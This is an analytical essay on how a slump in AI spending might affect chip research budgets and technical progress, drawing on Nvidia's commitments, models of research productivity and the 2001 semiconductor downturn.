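Nvidia's gross profit would not cover its expenses if its data-centre business disappeared completely. Its other products brought in $8.2 billion, which at the same margin would leave about $6 billion to cover $9.2 billion of expenses. Any plausible slump would be far milder. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes product costs would fall in proportion to revenue, which Nvidia's purchase commitments could prevent.

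Nvidia reported $50.3 billion of purchase commitments in October 2025, and they have since grown almost eightfold to $390 billion. The company forecasts revenue growth of about 75% in its next fiscal year, which would take its product costs to about $50 billion a quarter. At that rate, it could use up the commitments in roughly two years. If it had to pay for them on that schedule regardless of sales, it would owe about $49 billion a quarter. With another $9.2 billion of operating expenses, it would need $58 billion in quarterly revenue to break even, half the latest figure. Nvidia could lose 89% of its revenue before it had trouble funding research if its costs were flexible, but only 50% if these commitments were binding.

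That calculation is deliberately pessimistic. Some supply agreements run to the end of the decade, and Nvidia could renegotiate others or sell the finished chips cheaply. Its commitments would also help SK Hynix, Micron and TSMC, which would receive whatever Nvidia still had to pay for memory and packaging even if the finished accelerators sold badly. Nvidia would take much of the first loss, and its larger margin makes it better able to absorb that loss.

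Nvidia's obligations to customers are more worrying because they could become expensive just as sales fell. The company put its guarantees at $118 billion on its November earnings call, though those for newer cloud companies take effect only under certain conditions, which a general slump would make more likely. The full $118 billion equals about four years of Nvidia's research spending at the July-quarter rate. Shilov puts the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

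### Shareholders and budgets set in the boom

Shareholders may press for cuts well before a company runs out of money. In July TSMC raised its 2026 capital spending plan from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and its shares fell 4% despite record revenue (Constantin, 2026, *TSMC posted record $40 billion revenue. Its stock fell 4%*). Technology shares were falling generally, so investors may not have been reacting to the plan alone. If they were reacting to the plan, they objected to factory spending, which is also what firms find easiest to cut.

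If revenue fell, Nvidia could cut payments to shareholders before cutting research. It returned $28.1 billion through buybacks and dividends in the October quarter, about four times what it had spent on research in the previous quarter. Nvidia plans to use its remaining $227 billion buyback authorization by January 2028, which would require about $45 billion a quarter. It has no legal duty to buy those shares, but its managers might be reluctant to stop while the share price was falling. TSMC has less freedom to cut its dividend because it has told investors to expect steady increases.

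Rapid growth in research budgets could itself lead to later cuts. Suppose a memory maker had sales of $100 in 2025 and spent $10 on research. In 2026 its sales nearly quadruple, in line with Gartner's forecast for the whole memory market, and it doubles its research spending to $20, which is only about 5% of sales. If sales then return to $100, research will be 20% of sales, and the firm will probably want to undo some of the increase, though it might still spend more than it did before the boom.

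Equipment makers face a similar risk because their sales depend on chipmakers' capital spending. The trade association SEMI (2026) forecasts that worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment will rise from $165.9 billion in 2026 to $229.5 billion in 2028. If equipment makers everywhere spent 11.4% of sales on research, as the American ones do, they would spend about $26 billion in 2028. If they budgeted that amount but chipmakers cut their orders and sales fell back to the 2025 level of about $135 billion, research would take up 19% of sales. Chipmakers could therefore protect their own research and still cause research cuts at their equipment suppliers.

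Some reductions in spending might reduce research less than they seem to. At the end of June, TSMC owed NT$174 billion in employee profit-sharing bonuses and directors' pay, more than it had spent on research in the first half of the year. Only some of the bonuses go to researchers, but those would shrink with profit even if every engineer stayed. At Nvidia, pay in shares equalled nearly a quarter of operating expenses in the July quarter. If its share price collapsed in a slump, Nvidia might have to pay more in cash to keep the same people, which could make its research more expensive.

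A company can also slow its research without cutting its budget. TSMC has recently raised its research spending by about 20% a year. If it froze that spending for three years, it would avoid layoffs but end up spending about 42% less than if the growth had continued. For companies as profitable as Nvidia and TSMC, a freeze seems a much more likely response to an AI slump than a large cut.

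## How much technical progress depends on spending

The effect of a freeze or cut in research budgets depends on what drives technical progress. Some forecasters assume that a technology improves at its own steady rate whatever anyone spends, in which case an AI slump would not slow it. Others tie progress to production, because manufacturers learn by making things. If they are right, idle factories would slow progress even if every research team stayed at work. Economists who study growth usually tie progress to research, in which case freezing or cutting research budgets would slow it.

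### Time and production

In its general form, Moore's law is the claim that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

where t is the time in years and m is the rate of decline. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production, proposed that the cost of an aeroplane depends on how many its factory has already built:

cost = B × x^(−w)

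Here x is cumulative production, the total made so far, and w measures how fast the makers learn.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and several others on 62 technologies, from transistors and DRAM to beer. They fitted each formula to the data up to a given year, forecast later costs and measured the errors. Wright's law was the most accurate, but only slightly. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that it had a similarly small advantage over Moore's law. Forecasts from the two laws were usually wrong in the same direction and by about the same amount.

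Moore's law and Wright's law perform alike because output usually grows exponentially. Suppose a product's cumulative production doubles every two years while its cost halves every two years. Then cost also halves with each doubling of production, so both laws fit. In general, if production grows exponentially at a rate g and cost falls at a rate m, Moore's law is the same as Wright's law with an exponent of w = m ÷ g. The researcher D. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that the relation held closely across their data. They had too few technologies whose output had stopped growing exponentially to tell the laws apart.

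The same gap in the data affects the error margins of trend forecasts. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift, in which a technology improves each year by its average rate plus a random shock. They applied this model to 53 technologies, and their method gives a margin of error for a trend forecast like Nesov's. But that margin is based on past errors, so if output was growing in most of those cases too, it makes little allowance for a period when output stops growing.

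Wright's law does make a prediction about such a period. When annual output levels off, cumulative production rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, and after t years cost is falling at a rate of

m ÷ (1 + g × t)

How quickly a plateau slows progress then depends on what counts as production. If cumulative output of all silicon wafers is the measure and has been growing by 5% a year, a plateau takes 20 years to halve the pace of progress. If only AI accelerators count and their cumulative output has been doubling every year, the pace halves in about a year and a half. The broad measure seems more accurate for transistors, since phone chips and accelerators use the same manufacturing processes. The narrow one seems more accurate for advanced packaging, because AI accounted for nearly all of the recent growth in CoWoS capacity.

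### Evidence from wartime production

Ordinary data have another problem besides smooth growth. Falling costs lead people to buy more, so a link between high production and low cost doesn't show that production lowered the cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, reduced both problems by studying American military production in the Second World War. Demand depended more on military needs than on the price of weapons, and output rose steeply, levelled off and then fell.

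One example is an armoured car made by Ford. Monthly output peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. But the labour hours needed per car kept falling, and the decline roughly tracked the total number of cars Ford had built.

For larger groups of products, Lafond and his co-authors regressed changes in cost on changes in cumulative production, with a constant to capture any steady improvement over time. They then calculated how much of the average cost decline this time trend accounted for.

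| Data | Share of cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 33% |
| Unit cost of more than 500 military products | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven branches of the War Department | 54% |

Experience accounts for the rest. Once they had allowed for time and experience, the current month's output made almost no difference.

Saying that demand drives about half of technical progress and the other half arrives anyway overstates both halves for chips. Much of the wartime production was of fixed designs. Boeing's B-17 bomber, for example, had its basic design settled after 134 of the 6,981 aircraft. Progress in chips, however, comes mainly from replacing one design or manufacturing process with another. Lafond and colleagues also had no data on research for individual products, although federal research spending was growing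 fast during the war. Some of the improvement they attribute to time may therefore have come from government-funded research.

The study is a better guide to progress within a single node, where TSMC's engineers raise the yield of a process that already works. Learning of that kind may not carry over to the next generation. Lafond and colleagues cite Irwin and Klenow's earlier study of DRAM, which found that experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of seven cases, though it spread easily between firms. Lafond and colleagues' own results also vary a great deal between products. Another researcher found that productivity at the plant that built the B-17 stopped improving when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with Ford's armoured car.

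### The research behind Moore's law

In the best-known study of research effort, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, which the paper calls the effective number of researchers. This puts spending on laboratories and materials in the same unit as spending on people. By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year.

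Bloom and colleagues measured the output of this research by the number of transistors on a processor. They assumed that this number doubled every two years throughout, which is 35% growth a year with continuous compounding. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. Growth stayed the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so productivity fell by a factor of 18.

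The factor depends on whose research is counted. It is 8 if each firm's budget is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26 on a broader definition. For Intel alone it is 347, but that mostly reflects Intel's growth from a start-up that accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

Nintil, a blog about science and technology, examined the same data and questioned the choice of companies. Intel dominates the recent totals, and some of the others, such as Analog Devices, have little to do with fitting more transistors onto a chip. A recalculation with only TSMC and the equipment makers still showed effective research rising about eightfold. Using consumer prices instead of wages gave almost the same result.

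Nintil treats this as agreement with the economists' lowest estimate, but the periods differ. The economists' figure is an eightfold rise over 43 years, while Nintil's rise took only 20 years, from 1995 to 2015, or 10.5% a year. The companies closest to the leading edge may therefore have needed faster growth in research than the industry as a whole. Some of the difference is probably an artefact of TSMC's small size in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that narrow measures of research often grow faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base.

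Another complaint, made in a comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, is that it is odd to call ideas "harder" to find when each doubling now adds millions of times as many transistors as it did in the early 1970s. On this view, there is no reason to expect the same number of people to be able to do that. This is a fair objection to the wording, but a buyer of computing cares whether a constant research budget can keep delivering the same percentage improvement each year, and it can't if each doubling needs more research.

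A more serious problem is that the calculation doesn't establish that research caused the improvement in chips. Research and the number of transistors both rose smoothly, just as production and time rose together in the data behind Wright's law. If chips had improved by 35% a year for some unrelated reason, the calculation would have produced the same fall in research productivity. Erdil and colleagues say that in practice they often can't reject the hypothesis that research spending has no effect, because adding it to the model doesn't significantly improve the fit.

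Progress in chips requires some spending, since nobody would have developed EUV machines without funding. But spending might rise or fall by a third without much visible effect. Firms also benefit from research they didn't fund. According to Nintil, AMD's research budget grew 2.4-fold between 1996 and 2015 and Intel's 6.7-fold. Yet between 2016 and 2020, AMD's benchmark scores rose sixfold and Intel's by only half. TSMC makes AMD's chips, so AMD gained from research at TSMC and its suppliers.

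### What happens when research stops growing

The usual model of research, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, makes these possibilities precise:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. R is research spending, adjusted for wages. The exponent λ measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to R. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles the pace, and if λ is 0.5, it raises the pace by 41%. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances, and θ is a constant.

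Progress is steady when research grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. If g0 is the growth rate of A and gR is the growth rate of R, this means that

λ × gR = β × g0

With λ = 1, the figures of 6.8% and 35% from Bloom and his co-authors give a β of about 0.19. Each doubling of the transistor count then makes further progress about 14% harder. Over the 21 or 22 doublings in the period they studied, progress became 18 times harder.

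Now suppose that research stops growing. R is constant, so the growth rate g changes only because A keeps rising. It falls in proportion to A^(−β), and since A grows at the rate g, g itself shrinks by a fraction β × g each year:

dg/dt = −β × g²

It follows that 1/g rises by β every year. Starting from g0, after t years

g = g0 ÷ (1 + β × g0 × t) = g0 ÷ (1 + λ × gR × t)

The slowdown depends only on λ and on how fast research was growing before, not on β. It has the same form as the slowdown under Wright's law, with research in place of production. When λ = 1, A depends only on the total amount of research ever done, just as cost in Wright's law depends on the total number of units ever made.

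If λ is 1 and research stops growing after rising by 7% a year, progress runs at 74% of its old rate after 5 years and 59% after 10. The rate halves after about 14 years. The near-zero gains that Todd expected are much further off in this model, because progress takes about 130 years to slow to a tenth of its old rate.

Todd was still right that steady progress needs a growing budget. Ten years of flat research spending would yield about 7.6 years' worth of normal progress. If price-performance had been improving 1.4-fold a year, and all of that improvement slowed by the same proportion, a dollar would buy 13 times as much computing after a decade instead of 29 times.

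These results are sensitive to gR. Chip companies' total research spending grew by 5.7% a year from 2012 to 2023, but graduate pay in Nintil's figures rose by about 3.3% a year between 1995 and 2015. If pay kept rising at that rate, real research grew by only 2.4% a year, and a ten-year plateau would leave progress at 81% of its old pace. Using the 10.5% a year for TSMC and the equipment makers instead, progress would be at 49% of its old pace.

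Rising pay also slows progress during the plateau, because a company that freezes its budget in dollars can afford fewer engineers each year. If pay rises by 3.3% a year and research had previously grown by 7% a year, progress falls to 45% of its old rate after ten years, compared with 59% if pay stays flat. Better research tools would help offset this, and AI may take over some of the work of designing chips. If that let each dollar buy 7% more research every year, after allowing for rising pay, a frozen budget would keep progress steady.

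### Temporary and lasting cuts

A slump might also push research below its current level. Suppose research runs 30% below its planned path for three years and then returns to that path. With λ = 1, the industry would lose at most 0.3 years of progress each year, or 0.9 years in total. The loss would actually be about 0.84 years, because less advanced technology is easier to improve.

For the same reason, the industry gradually catches up. The missing research becomes a smaller share of all the research ever done. The delay falls to half a year ten years after the cut began, and to a quarter of a year after twenty.

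The delay is much longer if research stays 30% below its planned path permanently, even if it grows by 7% a year again. The delay then builds up over several decades towards five years. Research could stay below the path if engineers who lost their jobs in a slump moved to other industries and companies rebuilt their teams from a smaller base.

A deep and lasting cut would do more damage. At λ = 1, if research halves and then stays flat, progress immediately drops to half its old pace and falls to 37% of that pace after ten years. The decade would bring little more than four years of normal progress. Such a cut would be far deeper than those in past downturns.

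Lower values of λ make all of these losses smaller. The table assumes that research had been growing by 7% a year.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat research: pace after 5 years | 74% | 79% | 85% |
| Flat research: pace after 10 years | 59% | 66% | 74% |
| Research halved, then flat: initial pace | 50% | 59% | 71% |
| Research halved, then flat: pace after 10 years | 37% | 45% | 57% |
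| Research 30% below plan for 3 years: maximum loss | 0.9 years | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |

Bloom and his co-authors mostly assume that λ is 1, and use 0.75 as a check. One common reason to choose a lower value is that a growing field has to hire less talented people, but Bloom's group argues that their measure already allows for this, because less talented researchers earn less and so add less to spending. The other main reason is that companies duplicate each other's work. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Rapidus are all developing competing nodes, and each has to work out for itself much of what the others learn. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort, so a λ below 1 seems more likely than not.

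In a slump, the effect on chip progress would depend largely on which research was cut. If Rapidus gave up, the industry would lose mostly duplicated work, and accelerator buyers might hardly notice. But no other company could supply ASML's next generation of machines if ASML halved the team working on them. The model has only one number for research spending, so losing a billion dollars of it at either company has the same effect in the model.

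### The delay before products change

The calculations so far assume that research affects the technology at once, but new nodes and accelerators take years to develop. The simplest correction is to make today's progress depend on research done several years ago. If the delay is five years and research stops growing in 2028, new chips keep improving at the normal pace until 2033. Improvement then slows to 74% of that pace by 2038, five years later than it would without the delay. Similarly, if companies restored their budgets in 2031, products would start to benefit around 2036.

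Research done during the AI boom would reach the market in the meantime. Suppose research spending had grown by 7% a year for decades, then grew by 20% a year for three years, and then stayed flat. With λ = 1, the boom makes progress about 35% faster. After spending stops growing, it takes nearly four years for progress to slow to its pre-boom pace, and after ten years progress is still at 69% of that pace. If the boom ran from 2025 to 2027 and research takes five years to reach the market, new chips would keep improving at least as fast as before the boom until late 2036.

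This fits Nesov's reply that the effects of the recent investment haven't appeared yet. The 20% is roughly how fast TSMC has been raising its research spending each year, before any adjustment for pay. It could also mean that leading-edge research now has to grow by 20% a year just to keep progress steady, in which case a plateau would halve the pace in about five and a half years.

The small gain in density from N3 to N2 makes the pessimistic reading more plausible, but it is weak evidence because TSMC did much of the work on N2 before AI spending greatly increased its revenue. A14 and the nodes after it will be a better test. If they also bring only small gains despite much larger research budgets, the 7% used above was too optimistic.

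### How forecasting models treat hardware research

Some forecasters use this kind of research equation in models of AI's future. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how investment in computing and research leads to automation and economic growth. Its hardware equation has the same form as the one above, with A standing for the computing power a dollar buys.

GATE sets λ to 0.14 for hardware and β to about 0.077. Halving research would therefore slow progress by only 9% at first. If price-performance had been improving 1.4-fold a year, it would still be improving at 79% of that pace after ten years of flat research. These slowdowns are much smaller than those for λ = 1, and they depend heavily on a parameter that is very hard to estimate.

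Epoch AI also reports an estimate from Tom Davidson, who published a model of AI takeoff in 2023. He put the returns to hardware research at 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. The returns are the ratio λ ÷ β, so in the long run hardware improves about 5.2 times as fast as research grows. Dividing Bloom and his co-authors' 35% by their 6.8% gives nearly the same ratio. GATE's parameters imply a ratio of about 1.8.

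The ratio isn't enough to predict the effect of a slump. It is the same for λ = 1 and β = 0.19 as for λ = 0.5 and β = 0.095, but in the table above, ten years of flat research leave progress at 59% of its old pace in the first case and 74% in the second. Two forecasters could therefore agree about how much past research has achieved and still disagree about what a plateau would do.

In GATE, hardware progress can also slow without any cut in spending, because the model assumes that hardware has a maximum possible efficiency and reduces the growth rate as the technology approaches it. When hardware is halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale, a given amount of research produces half the growth it otherwise would. If chips improve more slowly in the 2030s, an analyst would have to work out how much of the slowdown came from limits like this before blaming research budgets.

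In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much the economy spends on chips, factories and research, with the aim of making people as well off as possible over time. The model has no separate chip companies, so it doesn't link hardware research to their revenue. Users can make the planner undervalue research or make it uncertain about what AI will be able to do, and either change can reduce investment. But the planner never loses access to credit and never has to cut a research team because customers have cancelled their orders. To simulate an AI slump, someone would have to estimate how far research would fall and impose that fall on the model.

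## The 2001 downturn

World chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, after a boom in internet companies, telephone networks and PCs. It was the industry's worst year on record, which makes it a useful test of whether a collapse in revenue slows technical progress. Chipmakers cut their equipment orders even more than their sales had fallen, but they kept introducing new nodes about every two years. Suppliers to telephone networks and makers of chipmaking equipment took much longer to recover than makers of PC chips.

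### The size and cause of the shock

In May 2001, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics expected chip sales to fall by 14% that year. By October it expected a fall of 32%, from $204 billion to about $139 billion, according to The Register's *World chip sales down 32% during 2001* (2001). It expected sales to fall by 44% in North America but only 23% in the Asia-Pacific region. The forecast of a 32% fall worldwide proved right.

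DRAM sales fell the most, by about 61%, from $28.9 billion in 2000 (Los Angeles Times, 2001) to $11.3 billion in 2001. Connors (2002) reproduces figures from the research firm iSuppli showing that only one of the 49 kinds of chip it tracked, 32-bit microcontrollers, sold better than the year before. Nvidia, which then made graphics chips for PCs, still increased its sales by 81%.

The steep part of the fall lasted about a year. Sales in September 2001 were 44.6% lower than in September 2000, according to Vision Systems Design's *Sales in worldwide semiconductor markets expected to grow in fourth quarter* (2001). Sales then levelled off at $30.5 billion a quarter, as demand for phone and PC chips began to recover. But they grew little in 2002, and in the middle of that year the Semiconductor Industry Association didn't expect them to pass their 2000 peak until 2004.

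*Global chip sales to recover in 2002* (Martell, 2002) blamed the downturn on slower economies, cuts in corporate spending on computers, and stocks that chip companies had built up because they expected too much growth, especially in telecommunications. Excess stocks make a downturn steeper. For example, a phone maker that uses 100 chips a month and has 300 in its warehouse can stop ordering for a quarter without making fewer phones. Intel's flash memory sales fell in the first half of 2001 because phone makers were using up what they had bought in late 2000.

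Equipment makers had a deeper and much longer slump. Their sales fell 41% in 2001, from $47.7 billion to $28.1 billion (Semiconductor Digest, 2002). Orders in the last quarter were 67% lower than a year earlier (Electronics Online, *Chip equipment sales fall*). Sales of lithography machines fell only 24%, compared with 57% for test equipment. Chipmakers need new lithography machines to start a new node, but they can put off buying more testers until they have more chips to test.

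Equipment sales fell by another 30% in 2002, according to Gartner (cited in Singer, 2003, *Chip Making Equipment Sales Slide*). They didn't pass their 2000 record until 2017 (SEMI, *2017 equipment and devices revenues shatter records but mixed results for materials*).

### What Intel and other chipmakers did

Intel was the largest chipmaker, with nearly four times the sales of its closest competitor. The table, from Intel's *Financial summary*, gives its results and its plans for 2002.

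| Billion dollars | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | Plan for 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 29.4 | 33.7 | 26.5 | – |
| Net profit | 7.3 | 10.5 | 1.3 | – |
| Research | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Capital spending | 3.4 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 5.5 |

Intel's profit fell by 88% in 2001, but it cut research spending by only 3%, partly by spending less on travel. It raised capital spending by 10% while the industry's total fell by 29% to $44.4 billion, according to Vision Systems Design's *Gartner Dataquest says 2002 marks the beginning of the road to recovery* (2002). Excluding Intel, the industry's capital spending fell by about a third.

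In March 2001, Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, told developers, "You never save your way out of a recession" (Waters, 2001, *Intel's Barrett*). He expected demand to return and wanted Intel to have new products ready. In Intel's *2001 Annual Report*, Barrett and the chairman, Andrew Grove, said that capacity "wilts like lettuce", meaning that factories go out of date so quickly that the industry can have too many old ones and still be short of new ones.

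Most of the capital spending went on two changes. One was the move to the 0.13-micron (130-nanometre) node, which Intel brought into production months ahead of schedule and was running in four factories by the end of the year. The other was an increase in wafer diameter from 200 to 300 millimetres. Intel expected the larger wafers to hold 2.4 times as many chips and to cut the cost of making each chip by 30%.

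In February 2002, Intel began shipping processors that combined the two changes. Intel (2002) said it could now make about four times as many processors per wafer as on the older node and wafer size. That figure was a little high for the chips it was selling. The 0.13-micron Pentium 4 was only nearly 30% smaller than its predecessor, partly because Intel had used some of the new space for extra memory. Dividing the 2.4-fold gain from the larger wafer by the chip's relative size of 0.7 gives about 3.4 times as many processors. Even so, buyers in the recovery got a chip that was much cheaper to make because Intel had kept investing in the slump.

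Intel could afford this better than almost any other company. It ended 2001 with $11.6 billion in cash and short-term investments and only $1.5 billion of debt. It also spent $4.0 billion buying back its own shares, more than it spent on research, so it could have lost much more income before it had to choose between research and factories.

The 3% cut also understates how much the slump affected Intel's research. The research budget had grown by about 22% a year from 1992 to 2000. At that rate, it would have reached about $4.8 billion in 2001 and $5.8 billion in 2002. Actual spending in 2001 was 20% below that path, and the plan for 2002 was 30% below it. No company could have kept up 22% growth for long, but the slump stopped it suddenly, so Intel looks more like an example of a research freeze than an exception to one.

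Intel's plan for 2002 also fits the usual order of cuts. The company intended to cut capital spending by a quarter and raise research spending by 8%, mainly to develop the next node, 90 nanometres. It said it could spend less on factories partly because larger wafers used capital more efficiently.

Foundries had less reason to expand. Large ones were using only 45% to 50% of their capacity in mid-2001, according to Design & Reuse's *Analysts debate if 2001 will be second year ever for IC unit* (2001). Chipmakers with their own factories had taken back work they had outsourced. Taiwan, home of TSMC, bought 65% less chipmaking equipment than in 2000, the steepest fall of any region. That figure includes purchases by TSMC's local rival UMC and Taiwan's memory makers, so TSMC's own cut could have been larger or smaller.

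The slump changed who owned memory factories. Toshiba decided to stop making commodity DRAM, and Micron agreed to buy its American plant, according to Design & Reuse's *2002 will bring more chip consolidation after worst year ever, says Dataquest* (2001). Samsung came out stronger and, helped by DRAM, was second only to Intel in chip sales by 2002, according to Vision Systems Design's *Preliminary statistics show semiconductor market to increase slightly in 2002*.

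### Whether new nodes came late

If the slump had slowed manufacturing technology, the time between nodes should have grown. The table compares the dates when any company first reached volume production at each node with two sets of dates for Intel's processors, one from Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* and one from Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021).

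| Node | First maker | Intel, Pillai | Intel, Flamm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 1999 | – |
| 130 nm | 2001 | 2001 | 2002 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 2004 | 2004 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 2005 | 2006 |
| 45 nm | – | 2007 | 2008 |

The first makers to reach each node kept to exactly two years between nodes. Intel took three years to move from 130 to 90 nanometres by Pillai's dates, but two by Flamm's. Pillai's date for the 130-nanometre node fits Intel's annual report better, so Intel may have been somewhat late to 90 nanometres, but it then reached the next node in only about a year.

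The earlier rows are weak evidence, because chipmakers had done much of the work on the 130-nanometre node, and some of the work on the 90-nanometre node, before sales collapsed. Research takes about five years to reach products, so the effect of cuts in 2001 and 2002 should have appeared around 2006 and 2007. Intel introduced its 45-nanometre processors at about that time, and they were not noticeably late. According to Flamm, Intel stayed on a roughly two-year cycle until 2014.

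These dates still can't rule out a small effect. If industry research would otherwise have grown by 7% a year, its fall of about 11% over 2001 and 2002 left it 16% below that path in 2001 and 22% below in 2002. With λ = 1, the highest value considered in the research model, this shortfall would have delayed progress by about 0.4 years, which would hardly show in dates that give only the year.

A larger delay fits the record less well. If research had stayed 22% below its path for another three years, the loss would have reached about a year, and Intel's nodes of 2010 to 2014 should have arrived late. They arrived on schedule, though they might have come even sooner without the slump. The 2001 evidence therefore counts strongly against the view that progress stops when revenue falls, but only weakly against the moderate slowdowns that the research model predicts.

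### Why chip prices are a poor guide

Chip prices, however, fell more slowly after 2001. Quality-adjusted processor prices fell by about 63% a year from 1994 to 2001 and by about 41% a year from 2001 to 2004. DRAM prices fell by 48% a year in the first period and 11% a year in the second. Someone with only these figures might conclude that the slump had badly damaged the technology.

Much of the change came from profit margins. Intel's gross margin fell from 62% in 2000 to 49% in 2001. A margin of 62% means a price 2.63 times the cost of production, and 49% means 1.96 times, so the price of Intel's products fell by about 25% relative to their cost in one year. Once margins started to recover, prices fell more slowly than costs. The slump made the late 1990s trend look faster than it was, and the recovery made the trend over the next few years look slower than it was.

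The measured rate of decline also depends on the dates chosen. In Flamm's figures for DRAM, which start in late 1999 and so include the crash, prices fell by about 30% a year up to early 2005. The 11% figure starts after prices had already collapsed.

Production costs reflect the technology better. The cost per transistor of Intel's leading processors fell by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005, with no visible break in 2001. Figures that Intel published in 2015, which Flamm reproduces, show a slower decline of 16% to 18% a year between 2002 and 2006. But they begin at the 130-nanometre node, so they can't show whether the decline had been faster before the slump. They are also averages across products, and Flamm suspects that part of the series is a long-run trend rather than measurements.

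### The end of rising clock speeds

Processor performance did improve more slowly after the slump. A processor's clock speed, the number of steps it can take each second, had risen with nearly every node for decades, but it stopped rising in about 2003 or 2004. In the February 2002 speech, Barrett had predicted chips running at up to 30 gigahertz, or 30 billion steps a second. Flamm reports that until very recently, the fastest processor Intel had shipped ran at 4 gigahertz.

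Heat, rather than the slump, held back clock speeds, although a research cut in 2001 might well affect products three years later. In the classic theory of transistor scaling, making each transistor 30% shorter let it switch about 40% faster and halved its power use. Twice as many then fitted into the same area, so the chip became faster without getting hotter. Once transistors became very small, their power use stopped falling this quickly, and higher clock speeds produced more heat than ordinary cooling could remove.

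Chipmakers responded by putting several slower processors, or cores, on one chip. This works well only if programmers can divide a task into parts that run at the same time, and many tasks don't divide easily.

To separate the two possible causes, Pillai models chip performance as depending on new manufacturing equipment and on how well designers use the transistors it makes possible. Performance grew by about 50% a year from 1990 to 2000 and 23% a year from 2001 to 2008. Better equipment kept arriving at about the same pace, so Pillai attributes the slowdown to chip design, where the Pentium 4 had taken the old approach to its thermal limit and multicore chips made less use of each extra transistor.

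Some of the slowdown came too early to be fully explained by either the heat limit of 2004 or the research cuts of 2001. Flamm finds that scores on standard tests of a single program rose by about 60% a year in the late 1990s, but by only a third a year from late 2000 to 2004. Designers would have settled the main features of the chips sold in 2001 well before the downturn. The test programs also changed in 2000, which may account for a little of the difference.

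More research money might have brought better cooling or better software for multicore chips, so the slowdown was partly economic. IBM reached 5.5 gigahertz in 2012 with advanced cooling that was too expensive for most computers. But money alone would not have restored the old link between smaller transistors and lower power.

The choice of measure can also create or hide a slowdown. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found that price indexes based on technical features such as clock speed showed a sharp slowdown after 2004. Their own index, which used measured performance, still fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, compared with 6% for the official index. Flamm doubts the 42% figure and thinks it comes from leaving out important chip features. Whoever is right, an analyst who measured progress by clock speed in 2005 would have found a sudden halt while transistors were still shrinking on schedule.

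### Communications chips

Telephone and internet companies had built far more network capacity than their traffic required, and their suppliers had expanded with them. Intel supplied this market through its Communications Group, which sold network processors, telecommunications boards and optical parts as well as office networking chips. The group's sales rose by 46% in 2000 and fell by 26% in 2001. The 2001 figure understates the fall because it includes sales from several communications companies that Intel bought that year.

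The group went from an operating profit of $319 million, about 9% of sales, to a loss of $735 million, about 29% of sales. Intel's main processor business lost 21% of its revenue, not much less than the group did, but still made an operating profit of about $6 billion. The main difference was therefore how much revenue each business could lose before it became unprofitable.

Communications chips also recovered later. Demand for chips in phones and PCs was growing again by the end of 2001, but Intel's outlook for 2002 reported weak demand from telecommunications customers. Martell found that chips for long-distance networks were the main exception to the fall in chip inventories in the middle of the year. Owners of unused network capacity have no reason to buy more equipment until traffic catches up, whereas people replace broken or outdated PCs even in a recession.

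Intel increased the group's research in 2001, mainly because of the acquisitions. In May, well into the slump, it bought LightLogic, which was developing optical modules for fast networks. Intel finished two of LightLogic's four research projects that year and expected to complete the others in 2002. Intel also kept developing optical parts for 10-gigabit links. But it cancelled nine projects at Xircom, a maker of PC networking cards that it had bought in March.

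Intel's optical work survived because profits from PC processors could pay for it. An independent supplier losing 29 cents on every dollar of sales would have had to use its savings or find new investors, just after investors had lost heavily on the same industry. Intel's experience is therefore close to the best case for optical research in the slump. It provides little evidence of how many independent projects failed, or how long those failures delayed faster optical links.

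AI accelerators resemble communications chips in that their main customers are building capacity ahead of demand, and could stop buying for several years if they build too much. But their manufacturing is closer to that of PC processors, because phone and PC makers also help pay for the nodes they use. If this comparison holds, a slump would threaten progress in transistor density less than progress in HBM or CoWoS packaging. Nvidia's profits make it more like Intel in 2001, while young accelerator designers are more like the optical start-ups of that time.

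### The strain on equipment makers' research

When chipmakers stopped expanding, equipment makers had no other industry to pay for their research. In the presentation *The R&D Crisis*, Hutcheson (2005), of the market research firm VLSI Research, warned that a flat market was forcing equipment makers to cap research spending. They earned too little from new machines to justify developing more. This pushed more of the burden of research onto chipmakers, whose own sales were growing slowly.

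Hutcheson calculated that chip sales had grown by about 6% a year since 1995, while research by chipmakers and equipment makers together had grown by about 12%. If similar rates continued from 2004 to 2020, research would reach 40% of chip sales, which Hutcheson called unaffordable. The forecast implies that the share was already about 17% in 2004:

40% ÷ (1.122 ÷ 1.065)^16 ≈ 17%

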